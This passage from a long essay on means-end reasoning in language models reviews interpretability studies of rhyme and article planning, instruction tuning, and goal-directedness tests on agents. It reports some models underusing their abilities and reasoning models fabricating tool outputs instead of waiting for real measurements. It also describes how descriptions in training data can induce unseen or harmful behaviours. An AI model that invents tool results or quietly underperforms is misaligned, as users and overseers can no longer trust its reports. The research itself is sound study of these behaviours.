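Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default, which a model can write without representing the noun that follows.

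When the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, the boost did harm as often as good, so most of its effect must pass through other features, such as those for writing "a" or "an". This is evidence against the explanation that "accountant" goes with "an", so that anything that makes the model more likely to write one makes it more likely to write the other. The models also behaved similarly on sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the answer is "is 1". This counts against the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, since "is 1 dog" is much less plausibly a single word.

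The fivefold boost changes only the model's activations. It strengthens the model's representation of its end, which leads to "an" because the weights already connect the two. In a model without that connection, the boost would not lead to "an", just as wanting even more to catch her train would not lead Dreier's Ann to do what catching it requires.

### "There are 1 dog"

The models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is" correctly in the sentences about dogs. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the smaller ones mostly failed. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the right verb. The smaller models nearly always gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". So they could work out the answer and still write the wrong verb before it.

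These models might work out the number only when they get to it. If so, they had no end when they chose the verb, so they didn't skip a means to one. That would make them different from Cara, who intended to sit her exam and didn't fill in the form.

Hanna and Ameisen's count of active features in the "a" or "an" test gives some support to this explanation. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active before the article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they failed, so their failures seem to come at least partly from having the end too weakly at the right moment. The largest of the five models had many planning features active even when it wrote the wrong article, so its occasional mistakes are the most like Cara's.

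The larger models made a different mistake when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. If the right answer was "are 3" but the sentence already said "is", they tended to write "1", which made the sentence grammatical but the sum wrong. The wide-scope version of the means-end principle likewise lets an agent restore coherence by giving up its end.

### Reaching a rhyme without preparing for it

To plan a rhyme, a model may have to choose a word seven or eight words ahead, much further than the distance from an article to its noun. Hanna and Ameisen had the same five models complete 985 couplets from their first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seemed to write most of each second line with little planning. Features that represent being near the end of a line then became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first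 line.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they took the original second line and the one the model had written when pushed towards the new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. The model then supplied the missing word while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. If it had written the second version to lead up to that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that version. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both. In the larger models, the push had changed the middle of the line by more than random variation would, but the changed words didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

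Hanna and Ameisen conclude that forward and backward planning both improve as models grow, but forward planning improves first. A model can represent its end, and even reach it, before it can use that end to choose the words leading up to it. So, at least in these models, having an end is not enough for means-end reasoning.

The largest model did show some planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was already active when the model wrote "in the". Boosting such features while the model continued a children's story sometimes led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But in at most 10% of cases, the model wrote the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

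Backward planning may come later because a model has to learn it separately for each kind of task. Learning to put "an" before "accountant" doesn't help it prepare for a rhyme. The same models did poorly at choosing between "el" and "la" before Spanish nouns, a task for which they had few planning features. In Chinese, a noun often needs a particular measure word before it, much as English has "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the planned noun, the measure word changed to match in up to 52% of cases. They describe the models as having piecemeal abilities rather than a unified mechanism. So these models seem to have many combining rules, each for a narrow kind of end.

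The usual training method may also put little pressure on models to plan. A model learns to predict the next token of text that people have already written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an" and the model continues from there, so it never has to finish a sentence it started badly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model by reward on text it has written itself may create more pressure to plan.

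### Improvising the same couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but they found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. They counted a word as planned only if a feature represented it in advance and suppressing that feature changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. No feature in the poem passed. The features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write "habit", when cues from the sound of "grab it" and from the idea of compulsion combined to select the word.

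In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) also found that changing features at the last token of the prompt affected the rhyme in this model, but changing them at the line break did not.

However, Gemma-2-2B did plan in some of the programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues gave it. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model chose an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked. On other tasks, and sometimes at the next token of the same task, the model improvised. This fits the idea of piecemeal abilities better than the idea that a model of a given size either plans or doesn't.

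### The case for planning in small models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), however, describes latent planning as universal among the 23 models tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Their method uses average activations instead of features. To make a model rhyme with "light" instead of "wing", they averaged its activations over 85 lines for each rhyme, subtracted the "wing" average from the "light" average, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations at the end of a first line. Before the change, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

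Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word without seeing what it had to rhyme with. All the models still produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the words they had written in the rest of the second line must have made it more likely. Lines written under a changed rhyme led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

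Maar and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Hanna and Ameisen, who found almost no backward planning in couplets, but the two studies disagree less about what the models do than about how much of it to call planning. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "in the" prepares for "night". When they examined one 9-billion-parameter model more closely, they found that two *attention heads*, parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, accounted for most of the effect on the middle words they checked. These heads made a significant difference only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line, and Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning at this range.

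Maar and colleagues also steered models between pairs of answers such as "whale" and "elephant", and the article before the answer changed to match in all 23. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one noun in each pair takes "a" and the other "an", so the difference they added might have contained a direct signal for the article. Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed in their test to rule out this kind of shortcut.

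### What a probe can't show

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model keeps the information about its rhyme. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activations. In the largest models of all three families they tested, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words that followed. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 67% of the time, while the other thirteen models, including one with 70 billion parameters, switched at most 7% of the time. Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the information was also present at the line break.

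A successful probe shows that the coming word can be worked out from the activations, but not that the model itself has worked it out. For example, if a model can only count in twos, a probe could easily predict that it will write "8" three steps after "2", but the model doesn't need to represent the "8" in advance to get there. Hanna and Ameisen give a more realistic example, in which they asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe could often predict the animal before the sentence began. But when they replaced the activations at that point with ones from a story that led to a different animal, the models wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time.

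Interventions can also mislead. If we change the activations at the word "wing" and the model then rhymes with "light", we may have given it a new plan, or we may only have made it continue as if the first line had ended in "light". In the second case, we have changed its representation of how the first line sounded, which is closer to a belief about the poem than to a goal. A model that improvised every word would then rhyme with "light" too. This is a problem for the evidence that models plan ahead in couplets, since Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both intervened at the end of the first line.

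Gemma-3-27B is a better candidate for having a plan, because from about halfway through its layers the rhyme depends on the line break and no longer on the rhyme word itself. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, which reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the most sensitive layer. But they measured only whether the rhyme changed, so the line break might just hold a copy of the sound that the model uses when it reaches the end of the line. Showing that it holds a goal would require evidence that it also affects the choice of words along the way. Lindsey and colleagues found such evidence when they removed "rabbit" and the phrase "like a starving" disappeared too.

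## Language model agents told to pursue a goal

If a language model plans the last word of a couplet, it does so in its activations, without being told which word to aim for. A language model agent is given its goal as text, in a prompt such as "Get to the goal square in as few steps as possible". The model writes a move, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The agent's goal is therefore a sentence, as it was in McCarthy's Advice Taker, and so are many of its beliefs about means. We could add the means-end principle to the prompt as well.

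These sentences make the agent act only if the model's weights already lead it to follow instructions. A language model trained only to predict text usually doesn't follow them.

### From continuing text to obeying

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a *base model*. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", which is sensible because requests often come in lists. We could put "Carry out the following request" in front, but the model might treat that as another line of text to continue. The added instruction would then fail for much the same reason as the premises Achilles wrote in his notebook.

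A base model will often answer a question if the prompt first gives a few other questions with their answers, because an answer continues the pattern. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used three such examples for its base models, which did not reliably follow instructions without them. A base model can use the examples because it already continues patterns, much as the Ann who already acted on her conclusions about what to do could use the means-end principle as a premise.

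The usual remedy is *instruction tuning*. Developers fine-tune the model on many pairs of instructions and responses, covering tasks such as translation and arithmetic, and it then follows instructions for tasks that were not among the examples (*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, 2026). Developers often add training by reward. In the usual method, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, *Are Language Models Rational?*, 2024).

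Hewitt and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning gives a model a rule for getting from an instruction to a suitable response. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama-2-7B, on 1,030 good answers without the instructions. An automatic judge then compared the model's responses to new instructions with those of a normally tuned version, so a model of equal quality would win half the time. They also fine-tuned models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from their titles.

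| What the model was adapted with | Win rate against the normally tuned model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

The model fine-tuned on answers alone, without the questions, did nearly as well as the normally tuned one. When someone asked the model trained on poems how the US states got their names, it gave an ordinary answer rather than a poem.

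The hand-written rules are the most surprising case. One rule gradually raises the probability of ending the text, another changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, and another makes repeated words less likely. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each token by the rules' probability for it, then rescaled the products to sum to 1. None of the rules refers to the instruction, so whatever connects the response to the instruction must come from the base model.

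A more direct test compared the probability that a model gives to the right response to an instruction with the probability it gives to a good response to some other instruction. The base model favoured the right response 80.4% of the time, and the normally tuned model 77.4%. So the base model can already match responses to instructions, but it gives more probability to text that isn't a response. In this it is a little like the Tortoise, which grants that Z follows and still doesn't accept Z.

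The base model's original training data might have included pairs of instructions and answers, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main tests on a model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The results were similar. The hand-written rules produced rather poor answers. Hewitt and colleagues thought only one of the three they printed was really good.

Researchers disagree about how much instruction tuning changes a model. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites evidence that it mostly affects stylistic words, while the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites evidence that it also changes attention and internal representations. Both could be right, since a model might need many internal changes to use an old ability in a new format. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds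 human performance* (2026) supports this possibility. In its tests of how well models keep track of things as a story goes on, instruction tuning improved some models' answers to direct questions by as much as 52.4 percentage points. But it didn't improve their performance on an indirect test of the same ability, and one small model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

Even after tuning, a model may also be unable to do what it can correctly describe. As the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* indicates, a tuned model can describe how often each outcome should occur but be unable to produce outcomes in those proportions. Similarly, a person might know that a coin should land heads half the time but fail to make up a convincing series of tosses.

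If Hewitt and colleagues are right, a model learns most of the rule for responding to instructions by predicting text that people wrote, and tuning then brings the rule into use. The rule is therefore built in by the time anyone gives the model a goal, and the model didn't learn it by being told to follow instructions.

### Learning a behaviour from a description

Developers can also train a model on statements about a behaviour, without any examples of it. This is closer to what we tried with Harry, who couldn't use the logical rule we told him. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned base models on descriptions of them. One description was that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text contained no German replies by Pangolin. The researchers then asked the model to answer a question as Pangolin.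 Their prompt was in English and didn't mention German.

Berglund and colleagues first trained models on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots' tasks, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to scoring errors. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the model scored 17%.

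The models found it much easier to state the descriptions than to act on them. Even the smallest learned to recall what a chatbot does when asked in an unfamiliar way. But when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts to act as that chatbot, the best score was 9%. A model could correctly state that Pangolin answers in German and then answer as Pangolin in English, much as Ann can recite the means-end principle from her chair.

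Still, 17% is well above 2%, and the model answered in German because the descriptions were about German. This is some evidence that a statement can produce a behaviour in a model that has never seen an example of that behaviour.

However, GPT-3 could already write German and tended to continue a text in ways that fit what it had learned about the characters in it. The descriptions gave it a new fact to apply in this way. To make the case more like Harry's, we would need to take a model that never acts on descriptions and train it on the description "this model acts on descriptions". If it then began to act on descriptions, the change in its weights would have produced that tendency. The model could not have acquired the tendency by acting on the description, because it did not yet act on any.

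In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues combined descriptions with training by reward. The model had to write a film review as a chatbot called Pangolin. It earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin was soon answering in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same material without those descriptions never began earning the bonus. The descriptions presumably made German likely enough for the model to produce it sometimes, and reward then made it a habit. Afterwards, the model often answered in German when playing other chatbots too, so the habit no longer depended on the descriptions of Pangolin.

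Later studies found connections in the other direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned from examples to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had told them they were.

A newer study, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), shows that descriptions can also affect what a model learns from examples. If training documents associate two behaviours with the same character, fine-tuning a model on one of them can bring out the other, which may be harmful. Developers have tried to use a similar effect deliberately by training a model on documents about desirable behaviour before fine-tuning it. Adding a description to the training data changes the model's weights, so it does more than give the model another premise, and its effects may appear only after later training on something else.

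### The key and the door

Once a model follows instructions, we can give it an end and see whether it takes the means. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent saw a whole grid in symbols and had to move one square at a time to a goal in as few steps as possible.

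In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to fetch a key first. In another, the researchers kept the key but removed the door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers ran each version about a hundred times.

| Grid | Took the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Door blocks the goal | 100% | 100% |
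| Key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Key on one of two equal paths | 67.3% | 71.4% |

An agent that takes a key *because* it is a means should take it when it helps and leave it when it only causes a delay. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key 100% of the time when there was a door and 17% of the time when there wasn't, which suggests that the door mattered a great deal. If the model went for every key it saw, it would have picked up far more of them when there was no door.

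But the prompt included more than the belief about means that the agent needs, which is that the key opens the door. It also included an instruction to go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door if a door blocked the agent's path. By following this instruction, the agent could get the key every time without working out for itself that fetching it was a means to the goal. The agent would still have to recognise that a door was blocking its path and find a route to the key. In a stricter test, the prompt would include what keys and doors do but not the instruction.

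Following the instruction doesn't explain why the agent took the key in 17% of runs without a door. Of its moves that didn't follow a shortest route to the goal, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt's advice to fetch the key could also have caused this, if the model acted on it without checking for a door. We could separate these explanations by giving the key a meaningless name, such as "object Q", and describing only what it does. If the model's associations with keys are responsible, the agent should then take the object less often in runs without a door.

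The third grid is harder to interpret. If the agent would otherwise choose each path equally often, 67.3% is clearly above chance. But both paths are equally short, so taking the one with the key isn't a mistake, and a person might also take it in case the key came in useful. The agent reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key, 71.4% against 75.5%, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

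Unlike the box-pushing network, whose goal was fixed in its weights, GPT-OSS-20B can be given a different goal in the prompt. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers swapped the start and the goal, or rotated or reflected the grid. However the agent gets from its goal to the means, it can do so for a goal anywhere on the grid, which is a step towards the generality of the means-end principle.

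### Mistakes about the grid

An agent that goes the wrong way may have failed to take the means to its end, or it may have taken what it wrongly believed was the means. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the agent's representation of the grid from its activations.

The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They located the agent and the goal approximately but often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the grid the probes decoded. On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so many of its errors may come from false beliefs about the grid.

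This percentage is less impressive than it looks because the agent has only four possible moves, and in an open area two of them may be equally good. A bad move on the real grid therefore has a fair chance of being a good move on a slightly different one. The agent's moves also matched the real grid better than the decoded one overall. This may be because the decoded position of the goal was imprecise and the researchers had to choose a single square for it. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, the decoded grids accounted for more of the agent's moves, but this test is also easier to pass.

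The researchers had less success when they tried to change the agent's behaviour. They replaced its activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, although replacing them in all the layers together did. So unlike the researchers who redirected the box-pushing network by editing its plan, they haven't found a particular place where this agent's goal leads to its next move.

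### Abilities a model has but doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate an agent's failure to use an ability from its lack of the ability. They define *goal-directedness* as how far a model uses the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Let R be the model's average result on a task, R₀ the average result of acting at random, and R* the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Then:

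goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

For example, suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

Finding R* is the difficult part. In the tower task, the agent had three to five blocks and could measure each as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. A single reading of an 8 cm block would typically be off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. The researchers gave each model a separate task of only estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that estimated every block with errors of that size and picked the two that seemed tallest. R* was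 the average height of its towers.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its whole task was to estimate a height. Taking fewer measurements would have been sensible if the models had still built the best towers, but most didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close enough to 1 that they might have been using their abilities fully.

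In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It then built a tower from the wrong blocks. Like Cara, who had the exam form open in front of her, it had identified the means to its goal but didn't use it.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether models did worse because they get worse at everything as their input gets longer, and found that this didn't account for the drop. In another task, the same two leading models carried out a plan for stacking blocks as well when it was part of the larger task as when it was the whole task.

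The models may also have had another end. Developers often train them to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be taking a good means to that end. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and they recognise that it may be trading this goal off against others. If it is, a low score shows that the model didn't do all it could for the goal in its prompt, but not that it failed to take means to its ends in general.

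The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the prompt, and in another that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. The encouragement improved its towers somewhat and the discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers fell far short of what it could have built.

The model is like the Ann who merely dawdles on cold mornings, in that it already acted on its prompt to a considerable extent. Another sentence could therefore strengthen the effect, but that sentence didn't supply whatever would have made the model keep measuring.

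### Tests on newer models

Newer models may well take more measurements, so these scores don't establish a limit on what language models do. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tests a related ability in more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It compares how much a model gains from a description of a task and from worked examples.

Claude Opus 4.6 made less use of a precise description when it answered without reasoning first, even though nothing else had changed. So even a recent model can fail to make full use of helpful information in its prompt. But GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the key-and-door experiment, benefited less from vaguer descriptions when it reasoned than when it didn't, and it made occasional arithmetic errors.

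The study also tested examples that contradict the description. When the prompt explained what would be true if the description were wrong, models that reasoned relied on the description less. These models can recognize that a description of their task may be mistaken, which is what we would want from an agent whose beliefs about means are premises.

### Which goal does it have?

Everitt and colleagues assume a particular goal in their measure, and the key-and-door results are easier to explain if the agent has some goal besides the one in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't objectively settle which goal an agent has, because the same behaviour fits many goals.

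Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. In the grid with a door, GPT-OSS-20B might likewise have been trying to reach the goal square, to reach it with a key, or to follow the prompt's advice about doors. Any of these goals would lead it to take the key.

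In the grid without a door, the agent took the key 17% of the time. An agent that wanted to arrive with a key should have taken it much more often, so this result is evidence against that goal. Further experiments could rule out other goals, but they would never leave exactly one. The same is true of people. We can't tell from Ann's behaviour this morning whether she wants to catch the 9:00 or any train that arrives by 10:00, but we can still find out whether she leaves when she believes she has to leave to achieve either goal.

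Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger objection to measures that compare an agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that wants cheese. A stone that can't move also does as well as it can. They acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues' measure could in theory avoid such results by taking the agent's abilities into account. In its formula, R* and R₀ are equal for the stone, so the stone's score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than perfect.

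They also doubt the value of looking for goals inside a system, because different systems can have the same goal in very different forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the networks had no common code for their tasks that the classifiers could read. It is weaker evidence that an individual network contains nothing we could identify as a goal or plan, since researchers did find a plan in the box-pushing network.

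Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model of an agent fits a system, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations. We can accept much of this and still use the experiments, because we don't need the one true description of an agent's goal to find out whether it takes the key more often when a door is in the way.

It also may not make sense to criticize a model for failing to take the means to its goal. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being *arational*, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply. They discuss beliefs and leave intentions for later work. In their view, a base model has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed only to help it predict its training text, whether or not that text is true. Training that rewards truthful answers can hold those states to a standard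 of truth, and so turn them into beliefs.

We could extend this to ends. Answering a request for a recipe with another request is a failure in a model that developers have trained to carry out requests, but not in a base model. This would justify calling Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurements a mistake. But it would only be a standard of proper functioning, like Raz's standard for people.

### Justifying every step

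Suppose we tell an agent to justify every step before taking it, and we count giving a justification as a step. The agent would have to justify its first justification before giving it, justify that second justification before giving it, and so on. This regress is vicious because every step requires an earlier one, so an agent that obeyed the instruction exactly could never do anything.

A language model would still start writing, because it computes each token from its weights and the text so far, which doesn't require a justification. The model therefore breaks the instruction with its first word, and may then produce a long series of justifications. Carroll's regress doesn't make action impossible, but something has to end the series before the model can act.

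A model can end its own text by producing an end-of-text marker, a token that has some probability at each point. Instruction tuning puts this marker after each response, so the model learns where responses usually stop. Of Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules, the one that gradually raised the marker's probability mattered most. Without that rule, the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%.

If the marker always has a probability of at least 1%, a model that samples its tokens will almost certainly stop eventually. The chance of its writing 1,000 tokens without stopping is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But a model can go on forever if stopping becomes less likely fast enough as the text grows. Suppose the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. Then the chance that it never stops is:

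(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

The model's ability to stop at any point isn't enough, because repetition might keep it going, since each repeated line can make another more likely. In Everitt and colleagues' height-estimation task, weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. Counting measurements would make such a model look extremely thorough, so the researchers compared medians, which are less sensitive than averages to a few endless runs.

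A developer can also set a *token budget*, a limit on how much the model may write. Arghal and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens per reply, but GPT-OSS-20B still didn't finish reasoning about large grids with many walls, so they used its "low" reasoning setting. A budget guarantees that the model stops writing, but if it runs out in the middle of a justification, the agent has no move to carry out.

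The program around the model can also impose limits. Arghal and colleagues ended most runs once the agent had taken one and a half times as many steps as it needed, to catch agents that were moving back and forth. Everitt and colleagues usually stopped runs after about a hundred steps and left those runs out of their results. Neither limit depends on the agent concluding that it has deliberated enough. If the agent had to reach and justify that conclusion first, the regress would return.

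Putting a sentence such as "Stop when you have thought enough" in the prompt may well help a model that follows instructions. But the model still has to get from judging that it has thought enough to writing the end marker, or a move in the form the program expects.

Longer reasoning often helps. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason longer could improve its mathematics and programming. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, reasoning also seemed to prepare the agent to act. A probe correctly predicted the agent's next move 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, while the agent's representation of the whole grid became harder to decode.

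More reasoning doesn't help if it is about the wrong things. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to dead ends. Setting its reasoning effort to "high" didn't fix this, and its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and hardly ever about where it had already been. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also kept returning to dead ends.

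A model can also fail to stop when it needs to act in order to learn something. Everitt and colleagues tried some models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies. To measure a block, a model has to write the command and then stop so that the program can measure it and return a number. These models kept writing and supplied a number themselves, so no measurement took place, even though they had the end and had chosen the right means to it.
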